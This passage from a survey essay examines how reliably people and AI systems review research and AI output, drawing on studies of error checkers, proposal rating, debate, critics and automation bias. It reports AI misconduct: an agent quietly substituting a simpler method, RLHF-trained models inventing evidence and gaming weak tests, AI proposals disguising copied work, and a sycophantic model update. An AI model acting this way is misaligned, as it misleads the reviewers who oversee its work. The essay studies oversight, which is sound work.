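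To find out what the checker missed, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60%. If both rates held for the whole collection, the average paper would contain about six and a half real mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.6). This estimate is very rough because the researchers chose the 60 papers for having at least one flagged mistake that looked substantive, and the 60% comes from planted errors.

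These reviewers were judging new research, so their task was closer to judging a new AI result than the task in the medical trials was. But a careful reader could confirm most of the errors from the paper itself or from a known fact, without knowing whether the paper's main claim was true. The study also doesn't prove that the reviewers missed these errors. A reviewer may have noticed a wrong formula but thought it too trivial to mention, or may have mentioned it to authors who never corrected it.

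The precision figure is also weak because the people who confirmed the mistakes had built the checker, and they judged its reports instead of reading the papers independently. That may have made them more likely to agree with it, a tendency known as automation bias.

The number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. It also rose when the researchers counted only the first ten pages, so longer appendices don't explain the whole increase. The researchers suggest that rushed authors and overloaded reviewers are likely reasons. Growth in ICLR submissions, from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026, makes this explanation plausible, but they did not measure how much time authors or reviewers spent on a paper.

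Some faults in experimental work leave no trace in the paper. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts to have AI agents carry out a research project. In one, the agent was supposed to combine two existing methods, but when it ran into time limits with only 1% of the training done, it rewrote the program to use a simpler, more familiar method. The project failed, so no reviewer saw it. If the agent had finished and reported using the planned methods, a reviewer would have had to read the code to discover the change.

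The paper from the one successful project was submitted to Agents4Science, an experimental conference for papers with AI systems as first authors. The conference audited the code. One human and three AI reviewers all favoured accepting the paper, though most considered it borderline. The human was less confident than any of the AI reviewers and criticised the paper's limited scope and weak comparisons, while one AI reviewer found no significant weaknesses. The human's doubts would have been more useful to an editor than that AI reviewer's report, but we can't tell from a single paper whose judgement was better.

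### Rating ideas before anyone has tried them

A reviewer of a proposal has to predict the results that a finished paper would report. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well experts do this in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.

In an earlier study, experts rated research ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI agent had written them, and judged the AI's ideas more novel. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and gave each of them one of these ideas at random, 19 from people and 24 from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers could adjust details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, scored the papers from 1 to 10.

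| Score | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The overall score for human ideas fell somewhat, and their other scores barely changed. AI ideas fell by one to two points on every measure. The AI ideas had been well ahead on all four measures before the work began, but were behind on all four afterwards. With only 43 projects, that final deficit could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why the AI ideas' scores fell so much more than the human ideas' scores.

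One of the first reviewers wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and depended entirely on the experiments. But the first reviewers still had to give a score, and they often based it on the assumption that the method would work. Once there were results, nearly all reviewers took them into account. The later reviewers also raised problems that had hardly come up before, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods, unusual measures of success and high computing costs. The first reviewers could probably have foreseen some of these from the proposal, so part of the gap may come from their not thinking to ask about them.

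Six of the AI's ideas also called for people to evaluate a model's output. This was too expensive, so the researchers who carried out the ideas used automatic scoring instead. None of the human ideas needed that change. One of the six had received high excitement scores, and a main reason was its plan to recruit native speakers of several languages. Reviewers of the finished paper then counted the lack of human evaluation against it. The gap remained when Si and colleagues left out these six projects, so the switch to automatic scoring explains only a little of it.

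The early scores were poor predictors of the later ones, which is the most worrying result for anyone choosing which AI proposals to fund. Most of the correlations were weak, and the one for excitement about AI ideas was moderately negative, so picking the ideas rated most exciting would, if anything, have led to papers rated less exciting.

The reviewers faced novel material, since nobody had carried out the ideas. But the study covers a narrow kind of research. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, small enough to try within three months, and they came from a model that is now more than two years old. With a better model, the gap between how promising the ideas look and how well they work might be smaller. Poor execution could also have spoiled a good idea, although reviewers rated the two groups of projects about equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original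 proposal.

### Proposals that only looked new

The experts in the earlier study had rated the AI's ideas as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, suspected that some of these ideas were not new. They gave 13 experts a total of 50 AI-written research documents and told them to presume plagiarism and look for the source. Most were new proposals, generated with the earlier study's software on topics that the 13 experts had chosen. The rest were four proposals from the earlier study and ten papers by a system called The AI Scientist, which other researchers had published to show what their systems could do.

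The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5. A 5 meant that every part of the method matched something in one or two earlier papers, and a 4 meant that a large part came from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The figure is 36% if it includes the cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors.

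One of the published examples proposed a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Its method followed a 2023 paper step by step but used different names, such as "resonance graph" for "weighted adjacency matrix". The expert reviewers in the earlier study had not noticed the similarity, but the 2023 paper's authors agreed that the two methods matched.

Gupta and Pruthi attribute this to the instructions. The earlier reviewers had to judge how novel and feasible an idea was, and had no particular reason to look for a source. That explanation seems right, and it implies that a high novelty score may mean only that the reviewer could not remember anything similar. Similar work is harder to remember when an idea is described in new vocabulary, which a model can easily supply.

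People told to look for plagiarism may also mistake ordinary similarity for copying. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the expert's score by two points or more. The study's main gap is that the experts did not examine any human-written proposals in the same way. Researchers also reinvent each other's methods, so the study can't show how much worse the AI was. Another limitation is that the documents came from 2024 models.

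Software was little help in finding the sources. The program that generated the proposals had a built-in check that searched for similar papers and discarded about 1% of proposals. To test such checks, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write proposals plagiarised from 480 papers. A model given both a proposal and its source detected the copying about 89% of the time. When the model had to search for the source first, the rate was 51.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 68.5% for GPT-4o. Turnitin, a widely used commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 proposals the researchers gave it.

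So the difficult part is finding the earlier paper, after which the comparison is fairly easy. Models have since become better at this kind of search, as GPT-5 showed with the Erdős problems. A reviewer today would do well to run such a search before judging novelty.

### When the answer key is an opinion

The studies so far usually compared reviewers' opinions with something firmer, such as a list of planted errors, an earlier paper or the result of an experiment. Many research decisions can be compared only with the opinions of other experts. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton built a test based on expert opinion for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems.

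Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question. They first worked alone for about six minutes per proposal, then discussed the proposals in pairs for about four minutes each and revised their scores.

When two researchers working alone compared the same two proposals for a question, they preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. After discussing the proposals in pairs, researchers agreed 49% of the time with the other pair, who had discussed them separately. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, which made up 65 of 353 comparisons.

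Baig and colleagues built the test from such confident judgements, keeping only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, many of which compared proposals for different questions. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. Models should be compared with that figure, but it describes pairs in which at least one expert saw a clear winner. For an ordinary pair of proposals, the 53% is a better guide to how often a second reviewer would agree, at least when reviewers have only a few minutes.

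The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice 60% of the time at its highest effort setting and 48% at its lowest. No other model did clearly better than chance. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this.

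The recorded discussions give some idea of why the experts disagreed. An AI model sorted the disagreements by cause, so the shares are approximate. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time would probably resolve most of these. In 23% the researchers made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations, and an experiment might settle some of those. In another 21% they gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. No experiment can settle those disagreements, and neither side is obviously making a mistake.

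What, then, does it mean to be "right" on such a test? Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

On these assumptions, experts who agree with each other 77% of the time are right about 87% of the time, and experts who agree 53% of the time are right about 62% of the time. A model that agrees with the first group in 60% of cases would be right in about 64%. Both the experts and the model would therefore be right somewhat more often than their agreement rates suggest.

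The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. Experts in a small field read the same papers and often share the same hunches. If a hunch is wrong, their agreement rate will be high even though they are all wrong. Something like this seems to have happened in the study by Si and colleagues. The reviewers' preference for AI ideas was statistically clear on all four measures before the experiments, but it disappeared afterward. If the researchers had used those first ratings as an answer key, a judge who preferred the human ideas would have scored badly.

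The same problem affects the models' scores, because a model that disagrees with the experts counts as wrong even when its judgement is better. I see no sign that this explains the low scores on TASTE, since a good judge should not change its verdict when someone swaps the order of the proposals. But if models come to judge research better than people, this kind of test will not show it.

The solution is to carry out the proposals and see which ones lead to something, as Si and colleagues did, but this takes a lot of work. Baig and colleagues modelled their proposals on human-written projects that were each meant to take one or two people four months. At that rate, trying all 50 proposals in the test would take one person at least 16 years. Some would still have no clear result, because they concern risks from AI systems that do not exist yet.

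## How AI output and AI help change a reviewer's judgement

The reviewers in the studies so far mostly formed their own opinion of the work, but AI can influence a reviewer's judgement. A developer may have trained the model to produce answers people approve of, and a reviewer may see another model's verdict before reaching their own. But AI help can also reveal an error the reviewer would have missed.

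### Training a model to win approval

Developers commonly train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, the reward model, learns to predict people's ratings and then scores the chat model's answers during training. Suppose raters approve 40% of wrong answers with a clumsy argument and 65% of those with a polished one. On questions the chat model can't solve, it then gets more reward for polishing its arguments, even though its answers are still wrong.

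Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small models. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the story answers. They could consult the story and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

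After RLHF, people approved the models' output more often, but it was hardly more accurate. On the reading questions, false acceptance rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On the programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. The reading model learned to quote selectively and invent evidence. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the students tended to write only a few simple tests. It learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the students' tests, were harder to read, and had fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

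These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they can't be used to estimate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) reports that the original training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from the part the model saw, and that the reward model saw none of the story. With full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. This re-examination covered one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human judgements.

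In the faulty set-up, the model usually could not find the right answer and the grader could not recognise it, so there was little to reward except a persuasive argument. In this one way, the set-up resembles research beyond the ability of both a model and its raters.

Later evidence also suggests that training for approval can make AI output more misleading. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase. On one benchmark, it also led to many more unverified claims, vague qualifiers and true but misleading statements. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. According to the re-examination, optimising for users' feedback has misled people in practice, but it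 is doubtful that Wen and colleagues measured how far ordinary training on paid raters' feedback does the same.

The study is one of the few to measure how often people misjudge AI-written code. Counting both false acceptances and false rejections, the students misjudged 31.3% of the programs the model wrote before RLHF and 45.7% of those it wrote afterwards. These rates come from ten students judging a small model's work under a time limit, so we can't infer much from them about professionals reviewing a coding agent's changes in 2026. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the old rates could be too high or too low. More recent measurements of how often programmers miss faults in AI-written code would be especially useful, but they are hard to find.

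### Doctors with partly wrong advice

A reviewer who sees a machine's suggestion may accept it over their own evidence. This is called automation bias, and researchers first described it in aviation. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a well-known review from 2010 traced it to how people divide their attention, since someone who relies on a machine to watch for problems spends less effort watching for them.

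*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians scored the diagnoses and the reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

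Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of doctors consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss was probably larger among those who read its advice. The trial compared flawed advice with error-free advice, so it does not show that the doctors would have done better with none.

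Wrong AI output seems to mislead experienced reviewers less often. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In a study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations from a model improved laypeople's diagnoses by about 13% when the model was right and worsened them by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. Differences in the cases or in the doctors' experience may explain why bad advice affected the radiologists but not these physicians.

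Evidence that seems to support AI advice makes it more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians were right in 70.8% of cases on their own and 82.6% with a model's help. They also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer. When the model was wrong, physicians who had the correct answer kept it 92% of the time if no source seemed to support the model's answer, but only 35% of the time if one did. A false citation can therefore mislead a reviewer more than a claim with no citation. This is also worrying for mathematics, where models have filled in missing steps by citing theorems that don't exist.

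Good AI advice can still do far more good than harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings of tissue samples. The pathologist changed from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 9.1% of readings, and accuracy got worse in 0.6%. Doctors get bad advice less often in practice than in the experiments with planted errors, where the researchers chose the error rate. But those experiments show what happens when the advice is wrong, which is when an overseer is needed most.

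Reviewers are likely to defer more to AI on new research questions, where its output is harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites work showing that people defer more to an AI system when they have more difficulty confirming its output independently. Bad advice can also affect people's judgement after they stop receiving it. Vicente et al. (2025) had 86 medical students classify tissue samples for an invented disease, and some of the students used a simulated AI system that was consistently wrong about one type of case. Those students kept making more errors on that type after the researchers removed the system. If researchers in a field learn about a new subject mainly from a model, they could pick up its mistakes in the same way.

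### Why a person and a model may do worse together

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed experiments on people working with AI. They found, according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), that such teams often did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The teams were more likely to outperform both if the people were better at the task than the AI, or if the AI did only part of the task. In a 2026 medical trial cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

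A person can improve on an AI's answers only where the AI is wrong, so an overseer's overall accuracy is a poor guide to their usefulness. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and usefulness separately in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

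Working alone, the committees were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. They often failed on different questions. On 12.7% of all questions, the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

Shi and colleagues then showed other raters Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Sonnet would get about 35 of every 100 questions wrong. Unaided committees would correct about 13 of those mistakes, and assisted ones about seven. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. The study did not randomly assign raters to get help, so some of these differences may come from the raters themselves.

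An organisation could instead collect the person's and the AI's answers separately and choose between them. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and other settings. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 points over the AI alone, and the study was far too small to confirm that difference. The model was about 19 points more accurate than the non-expert participants, and its confidence did not reliably predict when it was wrong. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

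### A model that points out faults

The simplest kind of help is a critic, a model that reads a piece of work and lists suspected faults and where they occur. The reviewer checks whether each fault is real, then accepts or rejects the work. This takes less effort than searching the whole work for faults, as long as most of the listed faults are real.

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, is the best-known early example. Jain and colleagues report that it outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. There was also a trade-off between thoroughness and accuracy, because a critic that lists more faults also invents more. Each invented fault takes the reviewer time to check, and a reviewer who has dismissed several may dismiss the next reported fault too quickly.

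A critic can also draw a reviewer's attention to the wrong place. In a very small test in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, in every run. For bugs that took specialised knowledge of the program's purpose to recognise, detection ranged from none of the runs to all of them. One program used the wrong method to interpolate a rate. In all five reviews of it, Claude missed this error, raised a concern about whether the data were sorted, and declared the program correct. A human reviewer who relied on those reviews would have checked the sorting and probably approved the program.

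*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a critic that gives only a score. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six patients with the help of ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

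That is a useful gain for very little of the doctor's time. However, the trial can't separate the effect of the warning light from that of the benchmark figure, and the researchers planted the errors in cases with known diagnoses. If all three models made the same mistake about a new result, they would give it a green light, and the reviewer would have more reason to trust it.

It is still unclear whether critics will keep up with the models they criticise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger models write better critiques but also produce work that is harder to critique.

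### Two models arguing before a person

A critic has no opponent to contest the faults it invents, but a debater does. In the experiments with human judges, two models, usually copies of the same one, defend opposite answers and reply to each other for a fixed number of rounds before a person chooses between the answers. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, which argues for an answer that is right half of the time.

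In early debate experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024), the debaters could read a source text that the judge could not. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) write in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that these debates helped the judges, and that optimising the debaters for persuasiveness helped further. When later researchers removed the hidden text, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. Much of the early gain therefore came from giving the judge missing information.

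In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) gave debaters a milder advantage. The debaters, both GPT-4o, had reference sources to cite. The 68 judges, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, assessed factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after a session with a single adviser. Each session took about 11 minutes, which is a long time to spend on one factual claim, though a research result would need far longer.

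When the single adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% of the judges who had started with the right one kept it. Debate seems to work partly by protecting people from being misled in this way. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

Carro and colleagues gave the debaters no private text. They asked people about scientific and technical subjects that few non-experts know, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while a single adviser again brought no gain (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

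The debate probably improved judgements by less than the measured rise in accuracy. There were only two answers to choose from, so people who start below 50% will tend to move towards 50% even if they just guess again. The people with a single adviser started near 50%, so guessing again would not have raised their scores much. The final scores, 57.6% after the debate and 48.8% with a single adviser, are a fairer comparison. More than four in ten judgements were still wrong after the debate.

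Several judges did better than one when Carro and colleagues combined their separate answers into a vote. The vote's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and to 65.3% when more confident judges counted for more. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62%. Confidence also helped identify correct answers, since judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74.0% of the time. But a reviewer who uses only those judgements has to settle the remaining cases another way.

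None of these experiments closely resembles novel work. Even without a private text, the debaters in the latest one had an advantage, because a large model's training data covers supersonic aircraft and most of the participants had not read about them. The debate passed on existing knowledge. When two models debate a new proof, the answer is in neither model's training data, and the honest debater may be unable to find the flaw, as happens with obfuscated arguments.

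The comparison holds better for flaws that a debater can find and a judge can then check. For example, a debater could have told a referee of the Momus proof to double the size of both boxes and see what happened to the inequality, which requires only the information on the page. An experiment on new results would have to count how often debaters find such flaws, and there is little human evidence on that so far.

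### Splitting an answer into small claims

Another method is to divide the work. A model breaks an answer into claims or subtasks, people check those that the model is unsure about, and the model combines the results into a verdict. For a sentence such as "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911, both in physics", a reviewer would check the two dates and the two subjects separately, and would find that one of the subjects is wrong. (The 1911 prize was in chemistry.)

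Xu and colleagues tried this on 191 questions for which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. Each question was split into an average of about nine subtasks, and a fifth of the subtasks went to people. Accuracy rose by 10 points on questions that need a web search, by 25 points on questions about long texts, and by 18 points on a set of very hard academic questions, but fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. Each figure comes from a small number of questions, so only the broad pattern is of much use.

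There was no gain on any of the three sets of questions about deception, because the model's subtasks did not address deception. When given a conversation in which an AI might be deceiving someone about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A person can answer every subtask correctly and still miss the fault if the model left out the subtask that would have revealed it. With a new proof, a model's list of steps to check may likewise omit an assumption that the model made but did not identify.

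Splitting a task also helps less when the model fills in the answers. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people could edit the model's suggested answers to subtasks and had to supply those for which the model's confidence was low. On one set of questions about cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96% of the answers in advance, so people mostly read what it had written. Across all the questions, this method raised accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on questions that the comparison model, Gemini, got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

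### Sending people the doubtful cases

The clearest success in combining people and AI comes from Google DeepMind, where Jain and colleagues worked with 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers to real users. Careful raters had already determined whether each sentence was accurate. An AI checker split a sentence into claims, searched the web, chose quotations and gave a verdict. It did this up to 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave the same verdict.

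The checker was correct on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among several of them. On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or less, it was correct on only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the human vote. Using the human vote for those sentences and the checker for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was only 1.6 points because those sentences, on which the human vote was about 11 points better, made up only 15% of the total.

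The researchers then tested nine ways of helping people with the doubtful sentences. When people saw the checker's reasoning and verdict, they did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong, so they gained little overall. A debate between two of its outputs neither helped nor harmed. The only version that clearly helped showed people the search results and quotations without any reasoning or verdict. With votes from people who had this help, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%.

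Practice may explain part of that last gain, since many raters had rated such sentences before. In a later round, individual raters without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and combining their votes with the checker's verdicts gave 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the checker's full output made them less accurate than giving them no help. Help that is useful to beginners may make experienced raters less accurate.

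This arrangement also works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its errors. The checker's confidence was a good guide on facts that anyone can look up. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was far too confident about the research conjectures it expected to solve, so a confidence threshold would have sent too few of the doubtful cases to people.

### What the remedies achieve and cost

The experiments used different tasks and models, but several measured separately how help changed people's accuracy on questions the AI got right and on those it got wrong.

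| What people received | Study | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three likely answers with reasons | Shi and colleagues | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |
| Subtasks, mostly filled in | Shi and colleagues | +11.5 points | −14.4 points |
| Two likely answers with reasons | Xu and colleagues | +17.4 points | +5.3 points (could be chance) |
| Search results and quotations only | Jain and colleagues | +8.0 points | +2.5 points (could be chance) |

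The last two rows cover only questions on which the AI was unsure, where people may be readier to disagree with it. Even so, the table suggests that giving reviewers evidence without a verdict is safer than giving them a list of answers. This takes little extra work, because the model has to collect the evidence anyway. A referee checking a proof could similarly be shown the exact text of every cited theorem beside the step that uses it. That would have exposed the invented "Quoted Theorem" in First Proof at once. It would not help the referee catch an error in a step that cites no source, and new work consists largely of steps without sources.

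People can also commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, and Shi and colleagues recommend testing it on the kinds of task they studied. But committing first isn't enough by itself. In the COVID-19 experiment, the judges recorded an answer and a confidence level before the single adviser began, and about half of those who were right still gave in when it argued against them. The first judgement does give an organisation a record, so it can see which reviewers changed their minds, ask what convinced them, and count how often the change was for the better.

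How much extra work it takes to form a judgement before seeing the AI's output depends on the task. A radiologist can rate a mammogram before seeing the suggestion and lose only a little time. For a long proof, forming an independent judgement means refereeing the whole thing, so the AI's report saves no labour and serves only as a second opinion. The referee could do less work by judging only the decisive step independently and then reading the AI's comments on the rest, but nobody seems to have measured how much protection that gives. Shi and colleagues found that even large increases in the time people spent did not consistently make them more accurate.

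A third remedy is to ask several people separately and take a vote, which worked in both the fact-checking and the debate experiments. This multiplies the work by the number of reviewers, and few people may be qualified to review a specialised result. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly two sources' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail on the same questions. The correlation was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 for a model paired with people working alone. A human reviewer therefore adds more than a second model of similar accuracy, provided that the reviewer has not already seen the first model's conclusion.

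## What an approval is worth, and how many can be given

A reviewer who catches most wrong work can still approve a set of results in which a third are wrong. The reason is the base rate, the share of submitted outputs that are correct before anyone reviews them. Call it p. If the reviewer approves correct work with chance s and wrong work with chance f, the probability that an approved output is correct is

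ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of correct outputs (s = 0.95) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2). If the reviewer checks 1,000 outputs from a model that is right 90% of the time, they approve 855 of the 900 correct outputs and 20 of the 100 wrong ones, so about 98% of the approved work is correct. If the same reviewer checks 1,000 outputs on harder questions, where the model is right 30% of the time, they approve 285 correct outputs and 140 wrong ones, so only about 67% of the approved work is correct. The reviewer is just as skilful, but there are seven times as many wrong outputs, and the reviewer still approves one in five of them.

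| Outputs correct before review | Correct after one approval | Correct after two independent approvals | Share of one reviewer's rejections that were correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 99.5% | 36% |
| 50% | 83% | 96% | 6% |
| 30% | 67% | 91% | 3% |
| 10% | 35% | 71% | 1% |

Rejections, by contrast, become less reliable as the model improves. When the model is right 90% of the time, the reviewer rejects 45 correct outputs and 80 wrong ones, so more than a third of the rejections are mistakes. An organisation should therefore recheck rejections if its model is strong and approvals if its model is weak.

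An approval is less reliable when the question is new, because the model is right less often and the reviewer, who has less to compare the work with, probably misses more errors. In the First Proof organisers' own trial, two of ten AI proofs were correct. At that base rate, an approval from the reviewer in the example would be right only 54% of the time.

Nobody knows the base rate p, the share of outputs that are correct, for new work. If reviewers approve a share a of outputs, p can be estimated as (a − f)/(s − f), but only if we know s and f, the shares of correct and wrong outputs they approve. In June, First Proof's referees passed 17 of 39 solutions. If they approved 95% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, about one of the 17 is wrong. If they instead approved 20% of wrong ones, about five are. The unanimous rejections make the 5% rate more believable, but only a test with planted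 errors could measure the rate.

### Two approvals and the errors they share

A second approval helps if the second reviewer makes different mistakes. If 30% of outputs are correct, two independent reviewers would both approve 271 correct outputs in 1,000 and 28 wrong ones, raising the share of approved outputs that are correct from 67% with one reviewer to about 91%. If the two always err on the same items, both approve the same 285 correct outputs and 140 wrong ones, so the share stays at 67% despite twice the work.

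Most real pairs fall in between. With the error correlations that Shi and colleagues measured, the example gives about 79% for a person paired with a model, which is half the gain that independence would give. It gives 75% for two models, or about a third of that gain. These figures are only a rough guide, because the questions in the study had little in common with refereeing.

Two human reviewers may also be less independent than they look, because both may have consulted the same model. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML, a machine-learning conference with over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers that year. The organisers barred some reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited help. They assigned some of the papers and reviewers to these two policies at random. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the barred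 reviewers admitted using a model anyway, and 36.5% of those allowed limited help admitted breaking the rules on its use at least once.

The choice of policy had almost no effect on paper scores or final decisions. This is mildly reassuring, but many reviewers ignored the rules, so the two groups differed less than the organisers intended. Average scores also can't show whether reviewers had started to miss the same errors. An editor with two favourable reports would benefit from asking both reviewers which tools they used.

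### More outputs than hours

A second approval also takes time, which reviewers may not have. Coverage is the share of outputs that reviewers can check:

coverage = reviewer hours available / (outputs × hours per review).

Suppose a group has 200 reviewer hours a month, and its model produces 100 outputs a month that take four hours each to review, so coverage is 50%. If 30% of the outputs are correct and the group reviews 50 outputs once each, it approves about 14 correct results and seven wrong ones. If it sends every approved output to a second, independent reviewer, it has time for only 35 outputs, and it approves nine or ten correct results and one wrong one. A group looking for leads to follow up might prefer the first plan, but a group publishing theorems should prefer the second.

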